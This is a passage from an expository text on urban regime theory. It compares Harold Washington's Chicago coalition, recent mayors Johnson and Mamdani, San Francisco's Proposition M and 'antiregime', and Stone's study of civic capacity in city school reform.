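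A lawsuit over ward boundaries ended the deadlock. Black and white voters each made up about 40 percent of the electorate, but the council had 33 white aldermen and 16 Black ones. Hispanic voters made up about 15 percent and had one alderman. A federal court ordered new boundaries for seven wards and special elections in 1986. Washington's side gained four seats, which split the council 25 to 25 and let the mayor break ties. Several aldermen from the old majority then promised him their cooperation and said their leaders had forced them to oppose him. Once he could pass laws, they had more to lose by staying outside his coalition. The council confirmed the appointments it had held up, and in September it passed an ordinance that strengthened tenants' rights. Washington won re-election in April 1987 with 54 percent of the vote.

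### "Jobs, not real estate"

In 1982 a group of neighbourhood activists and researchers met to write an economic platform. They were angry about public subsidies that they thought enriched developers. Robert Mier, a professor of city planning, summed up their discussion in the slogan "jobs, not real estate". They wanted to keep factories, whose jobs paid better than most others open to people without a degree. Mier wrote parts of Washington's platform and became his commissioner of economic development.

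Because the council opposed him, Washington relied on executive orders and on money his departments already controlled. The city bought about $450 million of goods and services a year, roughly 10 percent of them from minority-owned firms. In April 1985 he ordered departments to raise that share to 25 percent and to buy another 5 percent from firms owned by women. The minority share reached 29 percent by the end of that year and 33 percent in 1987. Maynard Jackson, who had fought for minority contracting in Atlanta, visited as an informal adviser.

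The share of purchases from firms within Chicago rose from 30 to 60 percent. By one estimate, raising it to 90 percent by 1991 would create as many as 40,000 jobs in the city. Some of these would have just moved in from the suburbs, as in Molotch's game of musical chairs, but that could still matter a great deal to a West Side resident without a car.

Mier's department also paid neighbourhood organisations to do work that city hall had done badly or not at all. The number it funded grew from about 35 to more than 100, and their funding rose from $400,000 to over $3 million. The most capable visited small factories and helped with their problems. Dan Swinney, a labour activist, surveyed hundreds of such firms and found that most of those in difficulty could survive if help came in time. Often the owner was near retirement and had children who did not want the business.

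Factory owners were unlikely partners for a mayor with strong labour support, but many faced the same threat from rising land values as their working-class neighbours. When a developer turns the building next door to a factory into flats, the new residents complain about noise and lorries. The factory's site becomes worth more as housing, and its owner or landlord is tempted to sell. Donna Ducharme, who ran a neighbourhood jobs programme, proposed *planned manufacturing districts*, where zoning would forbid homes and most shops. This protects the use value of an industrial site by holding down its exchange value. Developers opposed the proposal, and Ducharme spent years persuading manufacturers and residents to support it.

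Washington got much less from large companies. Five big steel mills in the south-east of the city were closing or under threat, and he set up a task force to save what it could. Its research director, the economist Ann Markusen, argued in 1985 that steel was not a dying industry and that other firms employing many more people depended on it. But Inland Steel, the only steel corporation based in Chicago, never agreed to join the task force, and the task force did not recommend public finance to keep a mill open. In 1987 Washington ordered firms with certain city contracts or subsidies to consider applicants the city referred before considering any others. Employers resisted, and critics accused him of building a "patronage army".

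The results match Stone's rule fairly well. City hall could change its own purchasing without anyone's permission, and did so within a year. It needed the small manufacturers to cooperate, but they also needed something from the city. The steel companies operated internationally and needed little that Chicago could give them.

Until the special elections of 1986, Washington had neither a council majority nor the cooperation of large employers. The elections gave him only the majority. His appointments and the tenants' law then went through, but employers resisted his hiring order, as they might have before. This shows most clearly the gap between winning office and governing, though Washington had a working majority for only about a year and a half, which gave him little time to win employers over.

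None of this shows that poor Chicagoans got more work. Contracts help contractors first, and Chicago lost 36 percent of its manufacturing jobs between 1979 and 1989. Many of those jobs had gone before Washington's policies could have had an effect, and nobody can know how many more the city would have lost without him. But the programme never came near the scale at which Stone thinks people's expectations would change.

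### What survived Washington's death

The electoral coalition split within days of Washington's death. In December 1987 the council chose Eugene Sawyer, a Black alderman who had sided with Washington, as mayor. But Sawyer owed his selection largely to Washington's old opponents, and much of the movement wanted Timothy Evans. Richard M. Daley beat Evans by 55 percent to 41 in the 1989 special election.

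Washington's factory policies outlasted the coalition that had elected him. Sawyer kept most of the department heads, and the city created the first planned manufacturing district in 1988. Daley opposed such districts at first, but he approved two more in 1990 and later gave Ducharme a senior post in his planning department. She brought manufacturers, developers and neighbourhood organisations together to plan whole "industrial corridors", and by 1997 twelve corridors had received money for improvements.

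Daley was not yet secure in office and wanted the goodwill of people Washington's administration had helped to organise. Manufacturers saw the districts as their own achievement. After the *Chicago Tribune* attacked Washington's neighbourhood policies in a long series of articles, foundations paid university researchers to help neighbourhood groups defend the policies. So for several years the policies had supporters with resources, even though Washington was dead and his movement had lost.

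Daley's priorities shifted in 1995, and Ducharme left. The city came to rely on *tax increment financing*, in which it spends future growth in a district's property taxes on improvements there. It can borrow against that growth in advance. Expensive flats raise property values much faster than a metalworking shop does, so this method favours flats. By one count, only 15 of more than 110 such districts in Chicago were industrial. Some neighbourhood groups had also grown so comfortable with city hall that they neglected their members, and were in a poor position to object.

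The zoning lasted longest. The City of Chicago's *Industrial Corridor Modernization Initiative* lists 26 industrial corridors, with two-thirds of the land zoned for manufacturing, and 15 planned manufacturing districts. A zoning rule stays in force without anyone attending meetings, but it can lose its purpose if nobody defends it. In 2017 the city loosened the rules along the North Branch of the Chicago River, where the first three districts were, to allow offices and some housing.

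### Brandon Johnson since 2023

Brandon Johnson, a former teacher and an organiser for the Chicago Teachers Union, was elected mayor in 2023 with 52 percent of the vote. Unions supplied much of his campaign money and many of his volunteers. He promised to invest in the people and neighbourhoods that earlier mayors had neglected, and he began with a friendlier council than Washington had.

His early successes were regulations that employers would pay for, including more paid leave and a gradual end to the lower minimum wage for tipped workers. Measures that required the city to raise money fared worse. In March 2024 voters rejected a higher tax on sales of expensive property, which would have paid for services for homeless people. That November the council voted 50 to 0 against his plan to raise property taxes by $300 million.

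He then proposed a *head tax*, which charges large companies for each person they employ. Chicago had a small one until 2014. A council majority passed its own budget for 2026 without the tax, and Johnson let it stand. CBS News' *Chicago City Council group sends 2027 budget demands to Mayor Brandon Johnson* reports that the same 26 members wrote to him about the 2027 budget and again ruled out a head tax, but he proposed it anyway. *28 Chicago alders say Mayor Johnson's 2027 budget lacks votes to pass* (Flosi, 2026) reports that 28 members were demanding changes by 10 November 2026. Focal News' *Johnson's Revised Budget Adds Vacant Land Tax, Keeps Corporate Head Tax* (2026) reports that he was still short of votes on 25 November, with a deadline of 31 December.

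Johnson told WTTW News that "our values were more threatening to the establishment than we thought" (*Mayor Brandon Johnson Launches Reelection Campaign, Vowing to 'We Can't Go Backward'*, 2026). The reporter's summary of his term mentions outside events and "self-inflicted wounds". This resembles the old disagreement about Richard Lee, whose success Dahl attributed to his skill and Stone to his partners, although in Johnson's case the disagreement is about the reasons for a failure.

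Stone's typology supports the view that Johnson struggled because he lacked partners. He had the organisers and active base that progressive regimes need, but he never brought in the businesses whose money he was counting on. A tax can make companies contribute without their goodwill, but only if the council passes it. Yet the comparison with Washington suggests that skill mattered too. Washington faced a hostile council majority from his first day and still gained seats, while Johnson lost the support of a council he could once work with. Chicago will vote for mayor on 23 February 2027. According to CBS News' *Who is running for mayor of Chicago in the 2027 municipal elections?*, at least a dozen candidates hope to be on the ballot.

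### Zohran Mamdani's first year

Zohran Mamdani became mayor of New York in January 2026, having promised a rent freeze, free buses and universal childcare. The freeze needed the fewest partners, because the mayor appoints the board that sets rents for regulated flats. In June the board froze rents on a million flats (Associated Press, *Rent board fulfills Mamdani's vow to freeze the rent*, 2026). Free buses need the agreement of a state-controlled transit authority, and higher income taxes need the approval of the state legislature. *What Mamdani got* (McDonough, Pretsky and Donaldson, 2026) lists both wins and losses from his first session of lobbying the state. In September his office claimed that the city was better run, citing an annual management report, but his predecessor was in office for half of the year it covers. In December Republika's *Setahun Jelang Evaluasi Pemerintahan Mamdani,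 Apa yang Sudah Berubah?* (2026) still listed the city's finances among his serious challenges. An opinion article in City Limits, *Meeting the Moment?* (2026), urges him to challenge the city's wealthy interests. Stone would add that he also needs some of them as partners, because a rent freeze does not repair flats or build new ones. So far Mamdani has shown that he can use the powers of his office, but not that he has a governing coalition.

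### Other ways of sorting regimes

Elkin and the Fainsteins had sorted regimes differently in the 1980s. Elkin looked at how officials dealt with landowners and investors, how they won elections, and how much independence the city's bureaucracies had. Dallas was his main example of an *entrepreneurial* regime. Its business leaders picked candidates for nonpartisan citywide elections, and a professional manager ran the city, so business faced very few obstacles to shaping policy. He contrasted Dallas with older northern cities, which had *pluralist* regimes after the Second World War, where party politicians had to bargain with more groups. *Federalist* regimes followed there when national programmes gave poor and minority residents a stronger claim.

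Susan and Norman Fainstein sorted regimes mainly by period and by how officials responded to poorer residents. Until the mid-1960s, *directive* regimes cleared land with little regard for the people who lived on it. *Concessionary* regimes then yielded to protest, until the fiscal troubles of the mid-1970s produced *conserving* regimes, which tried to limit spending without losing control of the city. New Haven illustrates the first change, since Lee demolished Oak Street in the 1950s and set up an anti-poverty agency in the 1960s. Stone would classify Lee's coalition as a development regime in both decades.

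The Fainsteins' scheme shows well what many cities had in common at one time, but it fits Washington poorly, because he made concessions to poor neighbourhoods in a decade of austerity. Elkin's scheme explains why business found Dallas easier to govern than Chicago. Stone's scheme is the most useful of the three to a mayor with a plan, because only it starts from what a coalition wants to do and works back to what the coalition needs.

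### The market economy that Stone takes for granted

The British political scientist Jonathan Davies argued in *Urban Regime Theory: A Normative-Empirical Critique* (2002) that Stone wants cities to build fairer regimes, but his own evidence shows business keeping its advantage in city after city. Davies thinks the theory cannot explain why that advantage persists, because Stone starts from the division between elected government and private investment and studies what happens within it. If the market economy itself makes fairer regimes unlikely, anyone who tells mayors to build them needs to explain how it does so first.

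David Imbroscio, an American political scientist, shared the complaint that Stone had neglected economics, but drew a more hopeful conclusion. He argued from 1998 onwards that a city can change who controls investment by supporting small local firms, setting up its own businesses, or helping residents to own enterprises together. A mayor would then have other partners and depend less on large corporations. Washington's alliance with small manufacturers was a modest attempt at something like this.

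In his 1993 article, Stone pointed out that affluent suburbs organise much of their civic life around schools. A manager who thinks about profits at the office may spend the evening at a parents' meeting, so what people want from local government depends partly on whether they take part as managers or as parents. Bringing parents and community groups into a city's governing coalition could therefore change its priorities without first changing the economy. In a 2004 reply, *It's More Than the Economy After All*, Stone argued that his critics gave economic forces too much weight. He saw society as unequal but only loosely connected, with race, schools and civic organisations each having effects that can't be inferred from the economy.

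The suburbs are a weak example because, as Stone acknowledged, they have the tax revenue and confident parents that poor city districts lack. His broader reply is stronger. Chicago had the same market economy in 1987 as in 1982, but its government bought from different firms and funded different organisations. Davies is more convincing about the limits of such changes. One of Washington's officials said years later that the steel task force could never overcome the lack of a national policy, and Daley turned to real estate because it brought in revenue. Stone's theory describes this pull towards profitable projects well, but not how strong it is or when a city can resist it.

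### Does the typology predict anything?

Wang (2018), in *The Extent of Policy Integration and the Formation of Urban Regimes*, objects that regime typologies, including Stone's, list separate categories without common dimensions to explain how each type arises. This is a little unfair to Stone, who ranks his types by difficulty and lists what each one requires. But Stone's viability rule risks the same circularity as his explanation of New Haven, because we can always attribute a mayor's failure to missing resources.

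Wang also argues that Atlanta's leaders first committed themselves to large, interdependent projects, and became a close-knit coalition because none of them could then safely drop out. If he is right, an ambitious agenda can help create the cooperation it needs, and anyone who counts a coalition's resources when it takes office will underestimate what it can do.

As with New Haven's projects, a fair test of Stone's typology would rate a mayor's promises before anyone knew which ones the mayor would keep. Washington's record seems to fit the typology, but we already know how it turned out. Johnson and Mamdani are fairer tests because Stone published the typology decades before either took office. Both succeeded first with measures that needed few partners, and Johnson failed with those that needed new money, but we could have predicted that from common sense. Stone's more distinctive prediction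 is that a large election victory will not make up for missing private partners. The best evidence for it in Chicago is employers' resistance to a single hiring order in 1987.

The typology is therefore more useful for ranking tasks than for classifying cities. Washington's government collected the rubbish, presided over a boom in downtown offices, regulated landlords and tried to widen opportunity for the poor, all at once. Calling it one type of regime hides the fact that it had the resources for only some of these tasks.

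## San Francisco: the power to block without the power to build

Opponents of downtown growth in San Francisco won their largest victory without a mayor on their side, whereas Harold Washington's supporters in Chicago had won the mayor's office and then struggled to find partners. California lets citizens put proposed laws on the ballot, and in November 1986 San Francisco's voters passed Proposition M, which limited how much office space the planning commission could approve each year. The political scientist Richard DeLeon concluded that the winners had broken the city's governing coalition and created an *antiregime*, a political order that could block such a coalition's projects but could not govern in its place.

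### Six ballot measures in fifteen years

After the Second World War, San Francisco had a growth machine much like the one Molotch described. Domhoff's *Why San Francisco Is (or Used to Be) Different* recounts how large corporations planned to move industry to outlying areas and fill the centre with offices, hotels and convention halls. A redevelopment agency cleared land for them, using $128 million in federal money between 1959 and 1971. In the Western Addition, a largely Black district, it displaced about 14,000 people and left much of the land empty for a quarter of a century. Developers added 30 million square feet of offices downtown between 1960 and 1980, roughly sixty times the office space in the Transamerica Pyramid.

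Residents had stopped a waterfront freeway in 1959, but office towers were harder to stop. In 1975 opponents of high-rises helped to elect George Moscone as mayor, and he appointed a planning commission more sympathetic to them. It approved 8.2 million square feet of offices over the next few years, only slightly less than the 8.5 million approved in the previous five. Electing an ally had made little difference to what developers built, so the activists went back to the ballot, where they had already lost twice.

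| Year | What the measure proposed | Yes vote |
|---|---|---|
| 1971 | A height limit of 72 or 80 feet (accounts differ) | 37% |
| 1972 | A height limit of 160 feet | 43% |
| 1979 | Lower height limits downtown, in places 260 feet instead of 700 | 46% |
| 1983 | Developers to pay the full cost of the housing and transit their offices required | 49.4% |
| 1985 | No office approvals for three years | 41% |
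| 1986 | A permanent annual limit on office space (Proposition M) | 51.4% |

Brad Paul, a founder of the campaign, gives most of these results in SPUR's *Proposition M and the Downtown Growth Battle* (1999). SPUR is a planning association that began as a business leaders' committee in favour of urban renewal. Developers and their allies outspent the campaign by more than ten to one in 1979 and 1983, and by four to one in 1986.

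Both sides also argued about whether offices paid for themselves. In 1980 the Chamber of Commerce commissioned a study that found the high-rise district brought in far more revenue than it cost to serve. David Jones, a campaigner, noticed that the consultants had charged the district only for services delivered inside it, and therefore nothing for schools. When he added a share of the schools, hospital and parks, the district's costs rose from $36 million to $94 million, almost double its revenue. He then applied the Chamber's method to his own building of four flats and found that its revenue exceeded its costs by 10,000 percent. The comparison badly undermined the Chamber's study, although Jones's own figures depend on how much of the school budget one charges to office workers who live in other towns.

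By 1986 the campaign had more allies. Calvin Welch, one of its leaders, told the Los Angeles Times in *Downtown S.F. Joins Slow-Growth Ranks* that environmentalists who disliked the look of the towers had joined community organisers who blamed the towers for rising rents. Proposition M also directed planners to preserve existing housing, small businesses and neighbourhood character, which appealed to conservative districts far from downtown.

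The other side was divided. Developers had built too many offices, and owners of half-empty buildings had little reason to fight a limit on new competitors. According to Domhoff, the Chamber stayed out of the campaign, and only a late effort by Mayor Dianne Feinstein kept the result close. The margin was between 5,000 and 7,000 votes, depending on the account. It is therefore doubtful that the movement could have beaten a united business community in a tighter office market.

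### How the limit worked

San Francisco already limited new office space before Proposition M. In 1985 Feinstein needed a sixth vote on the eleven-member Board of Supervisors, the city's council, to pass a new downtown plan. To get it, she accepted a ceiling of 950,000 square feet a year for three years, with exemptions for millions of square feet already under review. SPUR's *The Making of a Downtown Plan* (1999), by planners who worked on the plan, explains that Proposition M made the ceiling permanent. The measure also halved the ceiling to 475,000 square feet until 1999, to make up for earlier approvals above the limit.

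Developers had to compete for the space. The planning commission and a panel of well-known architects compared their proposals in what people called the "beauty contest". San Francisco Planning's *Planning Commission Policy* (2020) describes the allowances after 1999. Every October the city adds 875,000 square feet to the allowance for large office buildings and 75,000 to the one for buildings of 25,000 to 50,000 square feet. Smaller buildings are exempt, and any unused allowance carries over to later years.

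The limit seems to have constrained developers very little at first. In 1988 a city planner predicted that companies would feel it by about 1991, because tenants were taking up 1.6 million square feet a year. But demand weakened, and Domhoff reports that requests never exceeded the limit in those years. Defenders of Proposition M credit it with sparing San Francisco the worst of the national office glut. The city's vacancy rate was 11 to 13 percent when some other large cities had 30 percent or more. The limit can't explain much of that difference, because nobody was trying to exceed it. The planners do concede that the "atmosphere of limits" helped, and the commission rejected every proposal in the first year of the 1985 ceiling.

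Proposition M's limit on office space mattered more later. In the decade before 2020, the planning commission allocated more than 12 million square feet to large projects. Only 8.75 million became available over those years, but the commission could also use allowance left over from earlier years. By September 2020 it had 24,949 square feet left and applications for 2.2 million. Proposition M had slowed office building over decades but still allowed a great deal of it in a boom.

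### DeLeon's antiregime

DeLeon published his argument in an article and a book, both in 1992. He thought San Francisco's old pro-growth regime had collapsed, but in *Left coast city* (DeLeon, 1992) he wrote that the city had "at best, an antiregime", set up to prevent the old regime's return. He expected the antiregime to be temporary. To govern, the progressives would have to settle their differences and find private partners willing to work within slow-growth rules.

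He distinguished three kinds of leftism in the city, liberalism, environmentalism and populism, partly by comparing how precincts voted on different ballot measures. Liberals wanted an active government that would help the poor, environmentalists wanted limits on growth, and populists distrusted large institutions, including city hall. Precinct totals can show that support for one cause did not guarantee support for another, although they cannot reveal how any individual voted.

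People can vote against the same tower for incompatible reasons. Suppose one neighbour wants to keep her view, another fears higher rents and a third dislikes traffic. All three will vote no. If the city then proposes subsidised flats on the site, the second neighbour will welcome them, but the other two may fight them as hard as they fought the tower. Something like this happened on Potrero Hill in 1990, when residents opposed a plan for low-income housing with every argument they could find, including one about an endangered spider.

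The movement also had difficulty finding suitable private partners. It favored small businesses, which had produced most of the city's recent job growth, but DeLeon doubted that they alone could supply the jobs and incomes that poorer supporters needed while preserving the quality of life that better-off supporters valued.

Art Agnos's election as mayor in 1987 tested whether the movement could govern. He had run as a defender of all three kinds of leftism, but in office he supported waterfront development, a baseball stadium in China Basin and a large scheme of homes and offices on the old railway yards at Mission Bay. Many of his voters felt betrayed. The electorate rejected public money for the stadium by 50.5 to 49.5 percent and a waterfront hotel by 51 to 49 percent. In 1991 the progressive coalition split and Agnos lost to Frank Jordan, who favoured growth.

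Agnos's record fits DeLeon's account well. A mayor who wants to provide jobs and housing needs somebody to build things, and Agnos's supporters had organised to stop development. But both results would have been reversed if slightly more than one voter in a hundred had changed sides. The weak economy also plausibly explains much of the stalemate. In 1990 the Mission Bay developer lost a vote to exempt its project from Proposition M, and downtown landlords with empty offices campaigned against the exemption alongside the activists.

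### The growth coalition comes back

Domhoff argues that DeLeon was wrong about nearly everything, and plenty of evidence from the 1990s supports him. Voters approved the stadium in 1996, its new owners paid for most of it, and it opened in 2000. Willie Brown, who had worked as a lawyer for the Mission Bay developer, became mayor after the 1995 election. The University of California accepted 43 free acres at Mission Bay for a medical campus, which gave the project the large tenant it had lacked.

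Developers also found ways around Proposition M. They called new offices "business services" or "research and development", which the limit did not cover. A 1988 rule let artists live and work in converted warehouses, so developers built "live/work" lofts and sold them to lawyers and programmers. The city did not count the lofts as housing, and so lost $81.3 million in fees within a few years. In 1998 the city granted all 845 applications to build or convert space south of Market Street.

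In 2000 activists and Brown put rival measures on the ballot. SPUR's *Propositions K and L* (2000) identifies the main disagreement as whether to allow more jobs downtown, since both measures would have kept growth out of the Mission District, a Latino neighbourhood under pressure from internet companies. Brown's side spent $2.3 million and lost by 61 percent to 39. The activists' measure lost too, by 50.4 to 49.6, so the loopholes stayed open. Each side could defeat the other's proposal but lacked the support to pass its own, as one would expect in an antiregime.

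Voters then elected eight supervisors sympathetic to the neighbourhoods, enough to override Brown's vetoes. Before they took office, DeLeon (2001), in *Some Thoughts on District Elections and the New Progressive Majority*, warned that voters might abolish district elections again if the new board produced only gridlock. In 2020 he credited its members with taking more control of planning. The neighbourhoods' allies still did not hold the mayor's office. In 2011 the city gave up tens of millions of dollars in payroll taxes to keep Twitter from leaving, and technology companies gained the kind of systemic power that banks have elsewhere.

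DeLeon underestimated the developers, who had been waiting for a better market. He was more accurate about the progressives, who never formed a regime of their own. Development during the boom went mainly to railway yards, warehouses and an abandoned army base, where there were few residents to object. "Antiregime" therefore describes the established neighbourhoods better than the city as a whole.

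### What blocking won

Several opponents of redevelopment also got something built. In 1969 retired workers in Yerba Buena, just south of downtown, organised against an agency that was buying up their cheap hotels for a convention centre. Their leader was George Woolf, an 80-year-old former union organiser. Federally funded lawyers persuaded a judge to halt the project in 1970, the first time a federal court had stopped urban renewal because of inadequate plans. After three years of delay the agency let the tenants' own development company build 400 subsidised flats. The company's first building, with 112 flats, opened in 1979.

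The tenants could build because the agency needed them to drop their lawsuit and federal programmes would pay. Similar non-profit companies formed in other districts, and by 1984 together they received more housing money than the redevelopment agency. This is an exception to DeLeon's account, because people who had started by blocking a project became capable landlords and builders, though on a small scale.

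The movement also changed what developers offered. In 1981 the city began charging office builders a fee for housing, partly because activists were threatening another ballot measure, and it later added a transit fee. At Mission Bay, housing activists negotiated 1,700 subsidised homes out of 6,000, which Welch called "a hell of a deal". Tenants won stronger rent control and eviction protection in the 1990s, and those who kept their flats as a result benefited whether or not anyone had a plan for the city.

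These gains had two limits. Developers pay fees only when they build, so the movement's money for housing depended on the growth that many of its members opposed. Residents of established neighbourhoods could also use the same protections against subsidised housing. Domhoff describes how Proposition M strengthened "discretionary review", through which neighbours can demand a special hearing on a project and delay it until the builder gives up or makes concessions. Once residents of middle-class districts felt safe, they had less reason to help poorer districts.

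In March 2020 voters tried to link the office limit to housing. If the city misses its target for affordable homes, Proposition E cuts the annual allowance for large offices by the same percentage. San Francisco had met 60.3 percent of the target, so the allowance fell from 875,000 square feet to 527,625. Developers can exceed the limit if they supply enough affordable homes for their own workers.

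### Why San Francisco is short of homes

Proposition M limited offices and did not directly restrict housing. If anything, fewer offices would have meant fewer newcomers competing for existing homes. Other local rules did restrict housing. In 1978 the supervisors set a 40-foot height limit in residential areas, and discretionary review let neighbours contest even buildings that complied with the rules.

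But the housing shortage began before most of these rules existed. Jones calculated that office growth between 1965 and 1980 created demand for 92,000 homes, while the city added fewer than 20,000. He was arguing against offices and may have overestimated the demand, but it is hard to blame the small number of new homes on a height limit passed in 1978.

Changes in demand explain the timing of price rises better than restrictions on building do. Domhoff says that rents rose by 300 percent between 1993 and 2000, a figure that can hardly apply to sitting tenants with controlled rents. The building rules had changed little since 1978, while the technology boom had brought thousands of well-paid workers. Still, restrictions do the most harm in such years, when builders would have put up homes if the city had let them. We cannot divide the price rise into separate shares for demand and blocking,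 because each increased the other's effect.

State law also gave residents a financial reason to oppose growth, apart from any concern about views or traffic. Proposition 13, which California's voters passed in 1978, lets local governments reassess most property at market value only when it changes hands. Homes sell every few years and office towers rarely do, so downtown's share of the city's taxes fell from 21.3 percent to 13.3 percent between 1965 and 1980, by Jones's figures. A 1979 study for the planning department found that, because of Proposition 13, the city might spend up to 25 percent more on serving downtown than it collected there in revenue.

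Construction costs are now a large obstacle too, as San Francisco's latest attempt to allow more housing shows.

### The rezoning of 2025 and the state's deadline

California requires San Francisco to plan for about 82,000 new homes by 2031. The city had to change its zoning by 31 January 2026 or risk losing control over housing approvals and $100 million a year in state funding. Mayor Daniel Lurie, who had put $8.7 million of his own money into his 2024 campaign, according to Mission Local (2024), proposed taller and denser buildings across the north and west of the city. Axios' *San Francisco supervisors approve contentious up-zoning plan* (2025) reports that the supervisors passed his plan by 7 votes to 4 in December 2025.

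Local support was shaky. Joel Engardio, a supervisor who backed the plan, faced strong opposition to it in his district (Fortune 2025). Voters there removed him in September 2025, mainly over the closure of a coastal road to cars. Mission Local described the moderate coalition that ran the local Democratic Party as "in tatters". Tenant groups feared that developers would evict people from rent-controlled buildings, so the supervisors added protections. SPUR led the advocacy for the plan alongside housing groups and planning staff (SPUR 2026), so a governing coalition had at least begun to form. But the state's threat probably did as much to secure the seven votes as this coalition did, and the Mayor's Office presents the law as a way to keep local control in *Mayor Lurie Signs Historic Family Zoning Legislation to Make City Affordable*.

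The plan makes room for 36,200 additional homes by 2031, but the city's chief economist expected it to produce about 14,600 over twenty years. California Planning and Development Report's *CP&DR News Briefs November 4, 2025* (2025) gave a somewhat higher projection, about half the planned number by 2045, because of high construction costs and a weak market. The gap between the plan and the projections suggests that zoning is not the only obstacle.

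The planning commission approved the first project under the new rules in October 2026 (La Vie Zine, *San Francisco condo tower is first project to be approved*, 2026). By late November the city had issued about 7,000 of the 29,000 building permits the state expects by 31 January 2027 (Maxwell, *SF’s Housing Shortfall Could Mean Taller Buildings and More Upzoning*, 2026). The new zoning had been in force for less than a year, so most of the shortfall must have built up under the old rules. Gilman expects the state to require further changes (*State set to force S.F. to pass ‘drastic measures’ to boost housing*, 2026).

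Residents can still win individual disputes. A developer in the Mission District gave up 15 homes after talks with neighbourhood groups (Palma, 2026, *Wedge-shaped 24th St. housing project goes down to 6 stories*). In the wealthy Marina district, opponents are suing over a plan for about 800 homes on the site of a Safeway supermarket. The suit challenges fast-track approval, without an environmental review, for a site with toxic contamination (Redmond, 2026, *Marina Safeway lawsuit will be a key test of the Wiener-Yimby agenda*). The developer had already lowered the towers while adding homes (Jones, 2026, *Controversial Housing Project Gets Denser as It Nears Approval*).

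Winning such disputes protected many residents from particular buildings, but it could not house the people who kept arriving. Housing them required land, loans and builders, which the movement had only for its non-profit projects. The city's failure to build enough homes gave state legislators a reason to take over decisions that residents had fought for decades to control. Since July 2026, a state law known as SB 79 has set minimum heights and densities near major transit stops unless a city adopts its own plan with equal housing capacity. *A Deep Dive into San Francisco’s Illegal Efforts to Evade State Law* (2026), by San Francisco YIMBY, a group that campaigns for more housing, accuses the city of breaking that law to avoid building.

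State officials may not have the capacity to produce the homes either. Barnes (2026) argues in *How cities are going to lose all control over housing development, soon* that the housing laws set cities up to fail and then free developers from local rules. Whatever the legislators intended, meeting the permit target depends on people whom neither the city nor the state controls. San Francisco can issue a permit only if somebody applies for one, and few builders will apply while a new flat costs more to build than buyers or tenants will pay.

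## Eleven school systems: measuring civic capacity

By the early 1990s, most big-city school systems in the United States had gone through one reform after another without much improvement, even though better schools, unlike new construction in San Francisco, had hardly any opponents. Clarence Stone and a team of political scientists spent much of 1993 and 1994 studying eleven cities to find out why the reforms had achieved so little. They concluded that school reform is more likely to last where a city has *civic capacity*, the ability of its different sectors to act together on a shared problem.

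The US National Science Foundation funded the Civic Capacity and Urban Education Project. Its summary of the grant lists ten cities, including Miami and Philadelphia. The researchers ended up studying the other eight (Atlanta, Baltimore, Denver, Detroit, Houston, Los Angeles, San Francisco and Washington) plus Boston, Pittsburgh and St. Louis. They did not choose the cities at random, so the sample can't be used to estimate how common civic capacity is nationwide. But it let Stone compare cities, which he could not do in his Atlanta study.

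### Plenty of reforms, few that lasted

The researchers took a long checklist of reforms to each city and expected some cities to be trying many of them and others few or none. *Building Conditions for Sustainable School Reform in the District of Columbia* (Henig 1999) reports that almost every city had at least one example of almost every kind. Jeffrey Henig, who helped to lead the project, studied Washington. Its schools were so weak that the control board Congress had set up to rescue the city's finances gave them "an absolute F" in 1996. Yet they offered an Afrocentric curriculum, a school taught in two languages, a public service academy, courses in culinary arts and landscape design, and pilot programmes in 50 schools. Central offices often could not list all the reforms under way, and hardly anyone checked whether the reforms worked.

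The school systems had adopted many new ideas, which fits badly with two popular explanations of why schools fail to improve. Education specialists often blame a shortage of information about what works. Business leaders tend to blame resistance from inside, and in one survey 86 percent of executives agreed that unions and administrators usually resist reform. Henig thought educators behaved more like "gullible consumers" than "complacent bureaucrats". Frederick Hess, another political scientist, called the pattern *policy churn*, in which one set of leaders adopts a reform and the next replaces it before it has had time to succeed.

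Henig may have dismissed resistance too quickly. He admits that some of the reforms may have existed only in name, and a bureaucracy that wants to avoid deep change has good reason to welcome small pilot projects. Researchers cannot tell from a checklist whether officials adopted a reform out of enthusiasm or to avoid deeper change. Either way, a promising reform needs supporters who will stay with it long enough to spread it beyond a few schools.

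### Mobilisation and a shared understanding

*Building Civic Capacity* (2001), the project's main book, by Stone, Henig and colleagues, divides civic capacity into two parts. *Mobilisation* means that people from different sectors, such as business, city hall, the teachers' union, churches and parents' groups, commit to a joint effort. *Shared understanding* means that they see the problem in roughly the same way and regard it as the whole city's concern.

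A city can have participation without a shared understanding of the problem, or the reverse. Suppose a chamber of commerce thinks the schools waste money, while the teachers' union thinks they have too little. Both may send their leaders to the mayor's education summit and then lobby for opposite budgets. In another city, the two groups may agree that too few eight-year-olds can read, but if neither commits staff or money, their agreement won't improve the schools.

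El Paso, Texas, which was not among the eleven cities, managed both. *A Philadelphia Story* (Gold, Simon and colleagues, 2007) describes how a university, a religious organising group, chambers of commerce, public officials and a community college began working together there in 1991. They started with state data on the schools, which showed general weaknesses and inequalities between pupils. They also connected the city's changing population to its economic future, which gave employers a reason to care whether all children learned. They began training teachers and forming teams of teachers, parents and administrators in the schools only after taking these steps.

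### Why classrooms are harder to coordinate than downtowns

Richard Lee could rebuild part of New Haven once a few people agreed. In Detroit in 1995, a new way of teaching children to read would have had to reach 7,687 teachers in 268 schools. A mayor can see whether a hotel is going up, but nobody can watch thousands of teachers every day. Any benefit to the children may also take years to appear, and by then the mayor and the superintendent have probably left.

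School reform often asks people to give something up, whereas the partners in a building project usually gain by taking part. A union may have to accept new rules on transfers, administrators may lose their posts, and well-off parents may have to share a favoured school. Marschall and Shah (2005), in *Keeping Policy Churn Off the Agenda*, point out that many of those involved therefore have a strong incentive to defend what they have. In Stone's typology, ambitious school reform would be close to the hardest type of regime, which expands opportunities for poor residents.

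People also disagree about what schools are for, a question that investors in a hotel don't have to consider. Henig asks whether a city should prepare its pupils for college or for a first job, and whether it should encourage curiosity or enforce discipline.

Finally, dissatisfied families have other options. In Washington, parents who might have built a citywide movement put their energy into their own children's schools, went to court or moved to the suburbs. Each choice made sense for the family but left fewer people to work on the system as a whole.

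### What the researchers asked, and how the cities ranked

In each city the researchers collected documents and interviewed three kinds of people. "General influentials" included council members, business figures and union leaders. Community advocates spoke for parents or for racial and ethnic minorities, and education specialists knew the schools' programmes in detail. Marschall and Shah, who later reanalysed the interviews, count 516, ranging from 26 in Houston to 63 in Detroit.

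The interviewers asked people to name up to five groups that mattered in education decisions, up to three major challenges facing the city's children, and up to three things that would help the city do more.

Marschall and Shah used the answers to rank the cities by civic capacity. They took the four groups that people named most often, usually business, local government, community groups and school administrators. For each city they calculated how many members of each group named their own group as important, how far they agreed on the main problem, how far they agreed on the main remedy, and how many respondents named the mayor. They ranked the cities on each measure and averaged the ranks, so a low average means high civic capacity.

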